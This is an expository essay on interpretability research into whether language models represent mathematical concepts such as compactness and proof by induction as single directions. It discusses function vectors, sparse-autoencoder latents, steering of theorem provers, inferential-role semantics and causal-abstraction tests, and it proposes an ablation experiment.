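A researcher could still run a comparable test for compactness by training a probe on descriptions of metric spaces that use open covers and testing it on descriptions of other metric spaces that use sequences. Both sets would include compact and non-compact examples, with the obvious vocabulary removed. The probe would read the activations right after the model processes a description, before the model writes anything. If the probe works at that point, the two definitions share a readable direction. If it works only after the model has written an argument connecting them, the model probably links the definitions by reasoning rather than storing them together.

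## Is proof by induction a feature?

Unlike compactness, which is a property of spaces, proof by induction is a method of argument that applies to almost any subject. A feature for it would have to track a proof's method regardless of its subject. No one appears to have published a search for such a feature in a language model's activations. The closest experiments are on one-word tasks, copying, rule-following and the style of formal proofs.

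### One schema, three proofs

The first few odd numbers add up to squares: 1 = 1², 1 + 3 = 2², 1 + 3 + 5 = 3². We can prove by induction that the first n odd numbers always add up to n². For n = 1, the sum is 1. If the first k odd numbers add up to k², then adding the next odd number, 2k + 1, gives k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)², so the claim also holds for k + 1. Since the claim holds for 1, it holds for 2, then for 3, and so on for every positive whole number.

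The general form, or schema, has a gap P for the statement in question:

P(1)

for every k, if P(k) then P(k + 1)

therefore P(n) for every n

P(1) is the base case, and the assumption P(k) is the induction hypothesis. Nothing in the schema mentions odd numbers.

Structural induction applies the same idea to objects built from smaller objects of the same kind. Suppose a tree is either a single leaf or two trees joined at a new branching point. Then every tree has one more leaf than branching points. This is true of a single leaf, which has no branching points. If it is true of two trees with L and R leaves, they have L − 1 and R − 1 branching points. Joining them gives a tree with L + R leaves and (L − 1) + (R − 1) + 1 = L + R − 1 branching points. The inductive step assumes the claim for each of the two smaller trees, instead of assuming it for a number k and proving it for k + 1.

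Some proofs by induction don't look like inductions. To show that every whole number above 1 is a prime or a product of primes, suppose there are exceptions and let m be the smallest. Since m is not prime, m = ab for some a and b that are greater than 1 and smaller than m. Neither a nor b is an exception, so each is a prime or a product of primes. Then m is a product of primes, which is a contradiction. This proof has no base case and doesn't use the word "induction". But because m is the smallest exception, the claim holds for every smaller number above 1, which is what an induction hypothesis would assume, and anyone can rewrite the proof mechanically as an induction.

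### What a detector would have to catch

A detector for induction should meet at least these conditions:

- It is active on all three proofs above, and on their translations into French or Lean.
- It is inactive on text that only mentions induction, such as a history of the method or a page about electromagnetic induction.
- It is inactive on an argument that checks n = 1, 2 and 3 and declares that the pattern continues.
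- It distinguishes two proofs of the same theorem. One can also add the first n odd numbers to the same numbers in reverse order, which gives n pairs that each add up to 2n. Twice the sum is then 2n², and the argument has no induction hypothesis.
- It is active at the line that uses the hypothesis, as well as where the author announces the method.

Before labelling examples of induction, a researcher has to decide whether to include flawed attempts or only valid proofs. A well-known joke uses induction to argue that all horses have the same colour. If any k horses match, then in a group of k + 1 the first k match and the last k match, so they all do. The step fails for k = 1, because the two groups have no horse in common. A detector for attempts at induction should be active on this argument, but a detector for valid induction should not.

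Pairs of proofs of the same theorem would be the most useful data. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), which evaluates the quality of proofs by language models, includes a prompt that requires a model to solve a problem by a named technique. Such a prompt could produce the pairs, but a model told to use induction will probably write that it is doing so, and somebody would have to edit those statements out.

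This would show only that induction can be read from the model's activations. To show that the model uses the direction, a researcher would have to remove it and find that the model no longer concludes P(n) for every n from the base case and the inductive step, but can still do the algebra. The direction also can't supply the induction hypothesis, because the hypothesis is about squares in one proof and leaves in another. At most, the direction could cause later layers to retrieve the right hypothesis from the text.

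### Two other kinds of induction

Interpretability researchers often write about "induction heads", which have nothing to do with proof by induction. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) describes them as attention heads that find and copy repeated text. If "Steenrod" followed "Eilenberg" earlier in a document, then at the next "Eilenberg" the head attends to "Steenrod" and makes the model more likely to write it again. The usual test input is 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens, which contains no reasoning. Such heads could help a model copy an induction hypothesis from one line to another, but they would help equally with any other repeated text.

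Inductive reasoning, meaning generalising from examples, is different from proof by induction. Wang and Lei (2026), in *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for separate vectors for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (the last means reasoning to the best explanation). They gave a model two prompts for each question, one designed to support good reasoning and the other to undermine it. They kept the questions where the model succeeded with one prompt and failed with the other, averaged the activations over each answer, and trained a linear probe to separate successes from failures. They used the probe's weights as the vector.

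Adding the deductive vector raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on deductive problems from 49.0 to 55.2 per cent. The inductive vector raised its score on inductive problems, which measures overlap with a reference answer, only from 26.4 to 27.1. The three vectors were nearly orthogonal, and Wang and Lei infer that models represent the three kinds of reasoning separately. This is weak evidence, because random directions would also be nearly orthogonal and each vector came from a different dataset. Each vector also raised accuracy on GSM8K by a similar amount, from 76.3 per cent to between 77.8 and 78.3, so all three may partly encode something general, such as working carefully. Mathematical induction is a form of deductive reasoning, because its premises guarantee its conclusion.

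### A vector that starts a task

The best precedent for a direction that represents an operation is the function vector. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, worked with prompts that demonstrate a task by examples, such as a list of words with their opposites. They recorded each attention head's average output on these prompts. Then they shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, put one head's average output back at a time, and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. The heads with the largest effect, averaged over many tasks, form a set A. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, A had ten heads. The function vector for task t is a sum over this set:

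v_t = sum over heads in A of the head's average output on prompts for t

Todd and colleagues added this vector to the last token of prompts that contained a question but no examples. Across six tasks, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2 to 83.8. These figures cover only questions the models could answer when given examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary prose. When prompted with "When I think of the word [X], it usually means", GPT-J almost never wrote the opposite of X without the vector, but did so 68 per cent of the time with it. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) extracted function vectors from GPT-2 using a different way of choosing heads, based on how far each head's output on a task's prompts departs from its average output.

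Todd and colleagues argue that a function vector triggers a procedure in later layers rather than performing the task itself, because adding it near the end of the network has much less effect than adding it earlier. The same vector can turn "hot" into "cold" and "up" into "down". A direction for induction would have to work in roughly the same way on different statements P.

Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models and found little or no overlap between the strongest induction heads and the strongest function-vector heads. Removing function-vector heads impaired learning from examples much more than removing induction heads did. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the strongest function-vector heads did about as little damage as removing random heads.

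In principle, one could extract a function vector for induction from a prompt that lists theorems, each followed by the opening of an inductive proof. But the tasks that Todd and colleagues used have very short answers, whereas induction organises a whole proof. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) also reports that function vectors tend to be effective only at key tokens, such as the colon before an answer. If the same holds for proof methods, a direction for induction might be present only where the model selects how to begin the proof, and averaging activations over the whole proof could easily miss it.

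### Values and pointers

In a computer program, a value is a piece of data and a pointer gives the location of a value. Hoang and colleagues apply this distinction to SAE latents. A value-like feature is tied to fixed information, such as facts about Paris. A pointer-like feature is tied to an operation on whatever the context supplies. A feature for induction would have to be pointer-like, because the context supplies P, the property to be proved.

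Their study of Gemma-2-2B included three pointer-like tasks. In the copying task, a sequence of random words recurs and the model has to give the word that followed it before. In the label task, the prompt assigns labels to sets of trigger words, such as "find" for "produce" and "smell" together. In the third task, the prompt gives rules about fictional kinds, such as "every storpist is a stopin", and the model has to complete one. Translation was a mixed case, because the prompt sets the task but the model has to know the vocabulary.

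For each task, Hoang and colleagues selected the latents that were active at the last token of at least 90 per cent of the prompts and consistently active across different families of prompts. They removed them all at once and measured accuracy on questions that the model had answered correctly before the removal, so the baseline was 100 per cent. As a control, they removed 20 random sets of the same size with similar levels of activity. The table gives the results for a TopK SAE, which fixes the number of active latents.

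| Task | Latents removed | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy with random sets removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 | 65.1 | 95.7 |
| Labels | 9 | 18.4 | 93.6 |
| Rules | 22 | 47.1 | 95.7 |
| Translation | 14 | 72.9 | 98.2 |

Nine of about 65,000 latents therefore made most of the difference between right and wrong answers on the label task. The overlap that Hoang and colleagues report implies that four of the five copying latents are also among the nine for labels. None of the selected latents was in the set for assigning cities to countries.

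The size of the effect depends on the dictionary. In a basic ReLU SAE, removing the five copying latents lowered accuracy only to 95.7 per cent. The controls may also be imperfect, because the selection rule had already picked most of the latents active on nearly every prompt, leaving few close matches. But that is unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

Hoang and colleagues next asked whether removing a latent has the same effect each time. For each prompt, they ran the model on the SAE's reconstruction with and without the latent, and compared the logits, which are the scores the model gives to every possible next token:

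effect = logits without the latent − logits with the latent

Suppose the vocabulary is "apple", "car" and "tree", and removing a copying latent lowers the score of whichever word the model should copy. The effects on three prompts might be (−1, 0, 0), (0, −1, 0) and (0, 0, −1). These vectors are perpendicular, so their average pairwise cosine is 0, even though the latent has the same function on each prompt. Removing a latent that always promotes "apple" would give (−1, 0, 0) on every prompt, with an average cosine of 1.

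The study tested whether each latent had effects in a single direction, along a single axis, in several distinct directions, or within a few dimensions. Across three SAE designs and four tasks, there were 239 pointer-like latents, counting a latent once for each task that selected it. Of these, 159 fit none of the study's categories. Of the other 80, 74 had diffuse effects, 3 had effects within a few dimensions, and 3 pushed in one direction. The table compares the pointer-like latents with the value-like latents for cities and countries, leaving out latents with too little data. The Matryoshka design trains dictionaries of several sizes, each nested inside the next.

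| Latents | Number | Effects within a few dimensions | Effects in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all designs | 239 | 3 (1.3%) | 3 |
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 1,078 (14.0%) | 5 |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 424 (36.3%) | 14 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 530 (30.3%) | 6 |

Value-like latents had more orderly effects, but they were no more likely to push in a single direction (25 of 10,632, against 3 of 239). The comparison is rough because the two groups were selected by different methods.

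Hoang and colleagues suggest that fixed vectors may be insufficient for controlling operations such as copying. Function vectors are a reason to doubt this as a general rule. The antonym vector is fixed and still steers the model, even though it promotes a different word for each query and so presumably has diffuse effects on the logits too. We should expect an operation to have diffuse effects, and it could still have a location in the activations, where each latent has one fixed direction. However, diffuse effects make a latent for induction harder to recognise, because a list of the tokens it promotes would reveal very little.

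None of the tasks involved a mathematical proof, and every answer was a single token, so applying these results to induction is an analogy. The analogy has some basis, since completing a rule about storpists means applying a conditional given in the context, much as one step of an induction does. But a proof by induction also establishes a claim for infinitely many cases, and none of these tasks requires anything like that.

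### Steering theorem provers

Kirtania and Iyer (2025), in *Steering Language Models for Theorem Proving*, did intervene on models that write proofs. They sampled 10,000 pairs of prompts in Lean. Both prompts in a pair present the same proof step, but one of them adds reasoning in ordinary language. They kept about 7,400 pairs for which the model's two responses were both valid and were different from each other. The steering vector is a difference of means, calculated at the last token of each prompt:

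u = mean activation with reasoning − mean activation without reasoning

They added 0.8u to the activations at selected layers of three 7-billion-parameter provers while the provers worked on two sets of competition problems: the miniF2F test set, which has 244 problems, and the Lean version of PutnamBench, which has 657 from an undergraduate competition.

| Model | Test | Without steering | With steering |
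|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma 7B | miniF2F | 26.6% | 28.1% |
| InternLM2-7B | miniF2F | 28.7% | 32.4% |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | miniF2F | 48.2% | 66.4% |
| InternLM2-7B | PutnamBench | 4 problems | 4 problems |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | PutnamBench | 6 problems | 7 problems |

StepProver's gain of 18 points stands out, but its size is uncertain. Kirtania and Iyer report that StepProver proved 128 miniF2F theorems without steering in their breakdown by proof length, but 117 elsewhere. If 128 is correct, steering added 34 theorems instead of 45. Under another search setting, the steered model proved only 50 to 52 per cent of the theorems, depending on the layers they chose. They report that random vectors did not produce the improvement, but give no figures. Most of the new proofs were short. The number with fewer than five steps rose from 76 to 94, while the number with more than 30 stayed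 at 11. Steering also caused some new failures.

Even if the full gain is real, the vector marks the presence of informal reasoning rather than a method of proof. For example, activations might have two entries, one for the method (1 for induction, −1 for anything else) and one for commentary (1 if present, 0 if absent). With commentary, an inductive and a non-inductive step give (1, 1) and (−1, 1), whose mean is (0, 1). Without it, the same steps give (1, 0) and (−1, 0), whose mean is (0, 0). The difference between the means is (0, 1), in which the entry for the method is 0.

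The steered proofs fit this reading. Steering led the model to write comments between the formal steps, and some of these were wrong even though Lean accepted the proof. Steering also helped StepProver prove one Putnam problem in another proof assistant, Rocq, where it had previously proved none. Kirtania and Iyer suggest that the vector may therefore also capture reasoning strategies that carry over between systems. But a habit of writing comments would carry over too, and the Rocq result is a single problem.

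The same formula could give a vector for induction if it were applied to pairs of inductive and non-inductive proofs of the same theorems. That vector would also capture phrases like "base case", so we would need to test whether it affects arguments about a smallest counterexample, which use the same principle, usually without those phrases.

### Traces of method in formal proofs

A method can affect a proof in ways beyond introducing its characteristic vocabulary. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Geometric Measurements of the Axiom of Choice in Neural Proof Embeddings*, used Lean's record of which proofs in Mathlib depend on the axiom of choice. He reduced 42,355 proofs to the names of their successive commands, such as "rw" for rewriting, and discarded the formulas. He then trained a small transformer to fill in missing commands, using only proofs that do not depend on the axiom. He averaged the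 network's activations over each proof to get one vector, and measured how unusual the proof was by that vector's distance from those of the nearest training proofs.

This distance distinguished proofs two dependency steps away from the axiom from proofs that do not depend on it, with an AUROC of 0.847. For proofs nine or more steps away, it did no better than guessing. Deleting telltale commands, such as the one that starts a proof by contradiction, lowered the AUROC only from 0.847 to 0.754. A network trained on theorem statements instead of proofs reached just 0.623. The signal therefore comes mostly from how the proofs proceed rather than from their subject.

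The network was small and purpose-built, so this is not evidence about language models, and an unusual proof is not a direction for a method. The labels are still worth borrowing. Lean automatically generates a principle of induction when it defines the natural numbers, so a researcher could identify inductive proofs by tracing which ones invoke it, without relying on the word "induction". She would have to account for how directly each proof depends on the principle, because Lean defines even addition by recursion, so nearly every theorem about whole numbers depends on it eventually.

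*SCOPE* (2026) comes closest to isolating the decision to use induction, but its model was trained to output that decision, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary model has a feature for it. The model plans a proof as a chain of operations and then writes the proof out. It planned the whole chain correctly for 117 of 218 problems, including all 13 that require one induction inside another. Yet none of its 218 written proofs was valid, which the study attributes largely to wrong numbers. The model reproduced each coefficient, exponent or constant correctly with a probability of about 0.79, and a typical proof contains about 15 of them. If the errors are independent, only about 3 per cent of proofs would have every number right.

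## Can a single direction carry an inferential role?

Searching a model for a direction for compactness or induction would be pointless if no direction could represent such a concept. The theory that meaning is inferential role seems to supply an argument that none could:

1. A concept is its inferential role.
2. This role relates the concept to indefinitely many others.
3. A direction has only a condition under which it is active, meaning that activations extend far along it.
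4. Something that has only a condition of activity cannot relate a concept to indefinitely many others.
5. Therefore no direction is a concept.

If the argument is sound, it rules out localization before anyone runs an experiment.

### Testing the premises

Fodor rejected premise 1, but it is more plausible for mathematics than for most of language, and the argument against localization needs only a weaker version of it. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) gives concepts two essential roles. In its abstractional role, a concept applies to some things and not to others, as "metro" applies to the systems in Munich and London. In its functional role, it enables people to do things, as a child who has the concept of addition can solve sums she has never seen. A direction that could fill only the abstractional role would therefore not be the whole concept.

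Premise 2 is true of compactness, at least if theorems about it count as part of its inferential role, which is the question holism raises. But a long list of relations is less of an obstacle than it seems, because one finite rule can cover infinitely many cases, as the method of adding digits and carrying works for every sum. Many consequences of compactness also follow from one another. If a model infers that a function attains a maximum, it can infer from this that the function is bounded above, so it needs no separate link between "compact" and "bounded above".

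Premise 3 is false. Probes and lists of top passages show only when a direction is active, but a direction also affects later layers, and the weights that read it determine how.

### A network with two inferences

Suppose a small network reasons about metric spaces. Its activation has three entries, each 0 or 1. The entry k is 1 if the space is compact, f is 1 if a certain real-valued function on the space is continuous, and s is 1 if a certain sequence in the space is a Cauchy sequence. Two units read these entries:

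attains a maximum = ReLU(k + f − 1)

has a limit = ReLU(k + s − 1)

If the text describes a compact space, a continuous function and a Cauchy sequence, the activation is (1, 1, 1) and each unit outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The table shows what happens after two changes to the network.

| Change | Activation | Attains a maximum | Has a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the direction for "compact" | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
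| Keep the direction, but set its weight in the maximum unit to 0 | (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

Removing the direction stops both inferences, so the network was using it. In the bottom row, the direction is active on exactly the same texts as before, so a probe would score just as well, and someone who labelled the direction from its top passages would choose the same label. But the network now infers from it only that Cauchy sequences have limits, which follows from completeness alone. The direction now functions as "complete" in the network's inferences, although it is still active only on compact spaces.

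In Brandom's terms, the weights that write to the direction determine the circumstances in which the network applies the concept, and the weights that read it determine the consequences. Changing the circumstances also changes the concept's inferential role. If the direction became active on every complete space and the reading weights stayed the same, the network would produce the false result that f(x) = x attains a maximum on the real line.

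The effects of a direction also depend on the rest of the activation. For a compact space with a discontinuous function and no Cauchy sequence, the activation is (1, 0, 0) and the maximum unit outputs 0. Removing the compactness direction lowers k + f − 1 from 0 to −1, but ReLU maps both values to 0, so the output does not change. An ablation is informative only on texts where the concept should affect the output. A researcher who tested only texts like this one would wrongly conclude that the network does not use the direction.

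### Vehicle and content

Philosophers of mind distinguish between the vehicle of a representation, the thing that carries it, and its content, what it represents. In the toy network, the vehicle is local because it is a single entry that a researcher can find and remove. But the entry has the content "compact" partly because of the weights on both sides of it, so what gives it that content is not local.

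Premise 3 can therefore be revised to the claim that a direction considered apart from any network has no inferential role. This claim is true, but it supports only the conclusion that a direction by itself is not a concept. A direction in a working model could still be isolated, used and general.

Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues, in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, defend a similar view of human concepts. They argue that concepts are points in a space with thousands or millions of dimensions, and that no vector has a meaning in isolation. Their example is a computer that has no built-in fractions and stores each one as a pair of whole numbers. One program might add pairs by the rule

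(a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd)

which gives (1, 2) + (1, 3) = (5, 6), or 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. Another program might use the rule (a, b) + (c, d) = (ac, bc + ad), which gives (1, 5). In that program the first number is the denominator, so the sum is 2 + 3 = 5. The pair (1, 2) is a half in one program and two in the other, and nothing in the pair itself determines which. Yet each program stores it in a definite place.

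Piantadosi and colleagues count a vector's distances and angles to other vectors as part of its role, along with the computations that use it. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) also looks for meaning in how a system's internal states relate to each other. On that account, a model has acquired part of the role of "postage stamp" once it assigns high probability to stamps being affixed to letters for delivery. Distances alone are probably too coarse to capture the roles of mathematical concepts. "Compact" and "complete" occur in similar texts and may have similar vectors, but they license different conclusions, so the computations that use the vectors have to account for the difference.

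A model can also learn part of a symbol's role without the rest. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained small language models on sums of positive digits, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. The symbol 0 occurred only as the last digit of answers such as 10. The models failed on problems that use 0 as a number, such as 2 + 6 + 0, but improved substantially after tens or hundreds of examples. Models already trained on English text needed about half as many. Withholding other digits in a similar way didn't cause the same failure, so a lack of examples can't be the whole explanation. The study measured only the models' answers, so the extra training may have changed how the models represented 0, or only what later layers did with it.

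### Language models and inferentialism

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, apply Brandom's theory to language models and argue that it explains them better than the theory that a word's meaning is its distribution over contexts. They describe the way models process language as fundamentally anti-representationalist. The view they reject is that language gets its meaning by mirroring facts about the world. This does not rule out finding concepts in the activations, since in their account of transformers, attention heads keep information in separate subspaces, which allows a model to represent concepts. They also acknowledge significant tensions between Brandom's philosophical commitments and computation with vectors, and call for more empirical work.

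If norms among speakers determine what "compact" means, as in Brandom's theory, then a direction in the model does not fix the word's content, even together with the model's weights. The theory does not settle whether the model has a local vehicle for that content, such as a single direction.

Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, gives a reason to expect vehicles of some kind. He argues that even a purely mechanical rule requires the system to identify a symbol and its position among other symbols, which he calls minimal semantic content. The toy network could not follow its two rules if it could not distinguish k from f. But this shows only that a system needs distinguishable states, which is a much weaker claim than that it has one direction for each concept.

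### Only a label?

A critic could accept all this and reply that a researcher who finds the direction has found only a label. Knowing that k stands for "compact" doesn't explain why the network concludes that a function attains a maximum. The explanation is in the weights, and someone who knew all the weights could predict the network's behaviour without the label.

The critic is right about where the explanation lies, but finding a single direction for compactness is still a discovery, because an equally competent network might not have one. It could use one direction for the open-cover definition and another for the sequential one. If different parts of the network used each direction, the network would draw all the same conclusions, but removing either direction would affect only how it handles texts that use that definition. A single direction that serves both definitions would show that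 the inferences share a component, and researchers could use it to find which weights to study.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) study such weights. They compare an SAE latent's encoder vector with the model's input vectors for tokens to see which tokens should activate the latent. They then apply the logit lens to the latent's decoder vector to see which tokens it should promote.

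They also apply the next layer's attention weights. An attention head computes a query for each position and a key for every position it can draw on, and takes most of its information from the positions whose keys best match the query. A latent can therefore change a position's query, which affects where the head takes information from, or its key, which affects how much information later positions take from it. A list of the tokens the latent promotes would show neither effect.

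Liu and Deng tested these predictions by removing latents. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing latents linked by the weights to a group of similar tokens changed the score of the most strongly linked token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. For comparable latents without such a link, the change was 0.02 to 0.13. For latents identified from the weights as narrowing a head's attention to a few targets, the median effect on attention was at least 43 times that of comparable latents. Each test used the text on which the latent was most active, so typical effects may be smaller.

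These results show that premise 3 is false of latents in real language models as well as of entries in a toy network, but they do not show that a latent has an inferential role. One of the token groups includes both "trusted" and "distrust", and a latent that promoted both "compact" and "non-compact" would be useless for inference. The two units in the toy network also resemble a transformer's perceptron layers, which the analysis leaves out. Extending the analysis to those layers would be a natural next step, but tracing a role through dozens of layers would be much harder, especially because latents tied to operations tend to have diffuse effects on the output.

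### Which space is compact?

Some inferences depend on which of several objects has a property. A continuous one-to-one map from a compact space onto a Hausdorff space always has a continuous inverse. If the starting space is Hausdorff and the target is compact, the inverse may not be continuous. For example, wrapping the interval [0, 1) once around a circle is continuous, but the inverse is discontinuous at the image of 0. If a model added one direction for "compact" and another for "Hausdorff", the sum would be the same in both cases.

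Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that models avoid this problem by binding fillers to roles. A filler is a piece of content, such as a word. A role here is a position in a structure, such as the subject of a sentence, not an inferential role. Binding a filler vector f to a role vector r means multiplying every entry of f by every entry of r, which gives the tensor product f ⊗ r. The activation is a linear function of the sum of these tensor products.

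Let "compact" be (1, 0) and "Hausdorff" be (0, 1), and let the roles "starting space" and "target" also be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Writing each product as a list of four numbers gives:

| Statement | Sum of the products |
|---|---|
| Compact starting space, Hausdorff target | (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Hausdorff starting space, compact target | (0, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0) |

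The two sums are now perpendicular, and a later layer can recover the property bound to each role by taking weighted sums. To find the starting space's property, it reads the first and third entries, which are (1, 0), or "compact", in the upper row and (0, 1), or "Hausdorff", in the lower row. Compactness has two directions, one for each role, so a researcher who found and removed only one would leave the other intact.

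Zhang and McCoy fitted representations of this form to three language models and three embedding models, using sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". The fits accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variation in the language models' activations and more than 90 per cent in the embedding models'. They also used the fits to build probes, SAEs and patches. For example, they calculated the difference between having one occupation and another as the subject, then added that difference to the activation. This had almost the same effect as copying in an activation from a run on the sentence with the other occupation.

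However, a good fit is weak evidence that "chef" has the same filler vector as a subject and as an object. The sentences drew on 77 occupations and five verbs, so with 128 entries per filler vector, the fit in the patching experiment could have assigned an unrelated vector to every combination of word and position. A better test withheld some combinations during fitting, and the fitted representation still worked for them, though Zhang and McCoy call this experiment exploratory. They also specified the roles by hand, which is easy for subjects and objects but much harder for the relations in a proof.

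### Interchange interventions

To show that a direction is the vehicle for a variable in the model's reasoning, we need a precise account of what a vehicle has to do. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give one in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They describe both the network and a simpler algorithm as systems of variables that affect one another. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the network's states can be mapped to the algorithm's states so that intervening on the network has the same result, under that mapping, as the matching intervention on the algorithm. They also note that a vehicle's content is often thought to depend on both its upstream causes and its downstream effects, which fits the toy network.

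In one example, a network checks whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, match. Two units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Their sum is zero only when the inputs match, but either unit alone can also be zero when they differ. The network therefore represents whether the inputs match with a direction across the two units.

The main test is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which a hypothesized algorithm predicts the result. In the toy network, suppose that one text describes a non-compact space with a continuous function, giving (0, 1, 0), and another describes a compact space with a Cauchy sequence, giving (1, 0, 1). The maximum unit outputs 0 for both texts. Copying k alone from the second activation into the first gives (1, 1, 0), and the maximum unit then outputs 1. The algorithm "if the space is compact and the function is continuous, infer a maximum" predicts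 this change. Copying the whole activation would only have reproduced the network's outputs for the second text.

In a real model, nobody knows in advance which entries or directions to exchange, so distributed alignment search trains a map φ that re-expresses the activation in new coordinates. The researcher exchanges some of these coordinates and converts the result back into an activation with the inverse of φ. Training adjusts φ so that the model's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of new examples on which they match. If φ is a rotation, the method searches for directions.

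Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test becomes trivial if φ can be any invertible function. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves it, under these assumptions:

- There are at most countably many inputs, which is true of texts.
- No two inputs have the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
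- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

This is roughly because φ can identify the input text from the activation, compute whether the space is compact, and put the answer in a separate coordinate. After the exchange, the inverse of φ can map the new coordinates to an activation that produces the required output. The researcher would appear to have located compactness in the network, although φ, rather than the network, had computed it.

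Sutter and colleagues then showed that this can happen in practice. Their main language task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm had one inner variable, the order of the names. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the larger ones had learned the task. With a non-linear φ, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent even in models with random weights. With a linear φ, accuracy came close to 100 per cent only in the fully trained model, and it roughly followed the model's own performance during training.

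Geiger and colleagues trace the problem to a much older debate. Early accounts held that a physical system runs a program if its states map onto the program's states, but later arguments convinced many philosophers that such mappings are too easy to find. Geiger and colleagues recommend approaching these questions through generalization. In an experiment by Sutter and colleagues, a non-linear map failed when the test sentences used names that had not occurred in training, which supports that advice.

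The transformer architecture also gives some reason to prefer linear maps. Each layer starts by taking weighted sums of the activation's entries, so the next layer can immediately use a direction but not a variable that only a separate ten-layer network can decode. This is not conclusive, because a model can spread its own decoding over several layers. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis for their language task but say they cannot justify this formally and recommend deciding case by case. A linear map could also find more than a single direction, such as all ten dimensions of the sum in Nanda and colleagues' addition network.

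### An experiment on compactness

A researcher could combine these methods to test whether a language model has a localized representation of compactness. The researcher would write short texts about an unnamed metric space X, without using the word "compact". Half of them would describe X in terms of open covers, such as "every open cover of X has a finite subcover" or "some open cover of X has no finite subcover". The others would use sequences, or completeness and total boundedness. Each text would end with a yes-or-no question for the model to answer immediately, such as "Must every continuous real-valued function on X attain a maximum?" In metric spaces, the answer is yes exactly when X is compact.

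The experiment would have four steps:

1. Train a linear map to find one direction, using only the texts about open covers and the question about maxima. Exchanging the component along this direction between a compact and a non-compact text should reverse the answers.
2. Keep the direction fixed and remove it from texts that use each of the definitions.
3. Ask about other theorems. Must every continuous real-valued function on X be bounded? Must every infinite subset of X have a limit point in X? Must a nested sequence of non-empty closed sets in X have a common point?
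4. Ask control questions that do not depend on compactness, such as whether the sum of two continuous functions on X is continuous.

Removing random directions would show how much damage any ablation does, and repeating the training on a copy of the model with random weights would show whether the map can succeed by itself. The views differ in what they predict when the researcher removes the direction:

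| View | Other theorems, open covers | Other theorems, other definitions |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle serves the whole concept | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| Each definition has its own vehicle | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Each inference has its own pathway | Little change | Little change |
| Vehicles depend on the position of X | Accuracy falls only where X has the same position | Accuracy falls only where X has the same position |

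The bottom row applies Zhang and McCoy's hypothesis to spaces. To test it, the researcher would add questions in which X is sometimes the starting space of a map and sometimes its target. The answers to the control questions should stay the same in every row.

Inferential role semantics concerns content, so it is compatible with every row. The argument against localization depends on the stronger claim that a concept has no local vehicle, which predicts separate pathways. The critic who calls the direction a label can accept any result but expects only the weights to explain it. To test this, the researcher could use the weights to predict which theorems the ablation will affect most, and record the predictions before running it. If the predictions were no more accurate than assuming the ablation affects all the theorems equally, the weight analysis would have added little to the label.

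The result would probably be mixed. Suppose that accuracy with open covers fell from 90 to 55 per cent on every theorem, while accuracy with sequences fell from 90 to 75. The direction would then be partly general, and the model would presumably have another way to get from sequences to the same conclusions. Early layers might represent the two definitions separately and later layers bring them together, so the researcher should repeat the experiment at every layer. She should also leave out any combination of definition and theorem that the model gets wrong before the ablation, since an ablation can't disrupt an inference the model doesn't make.
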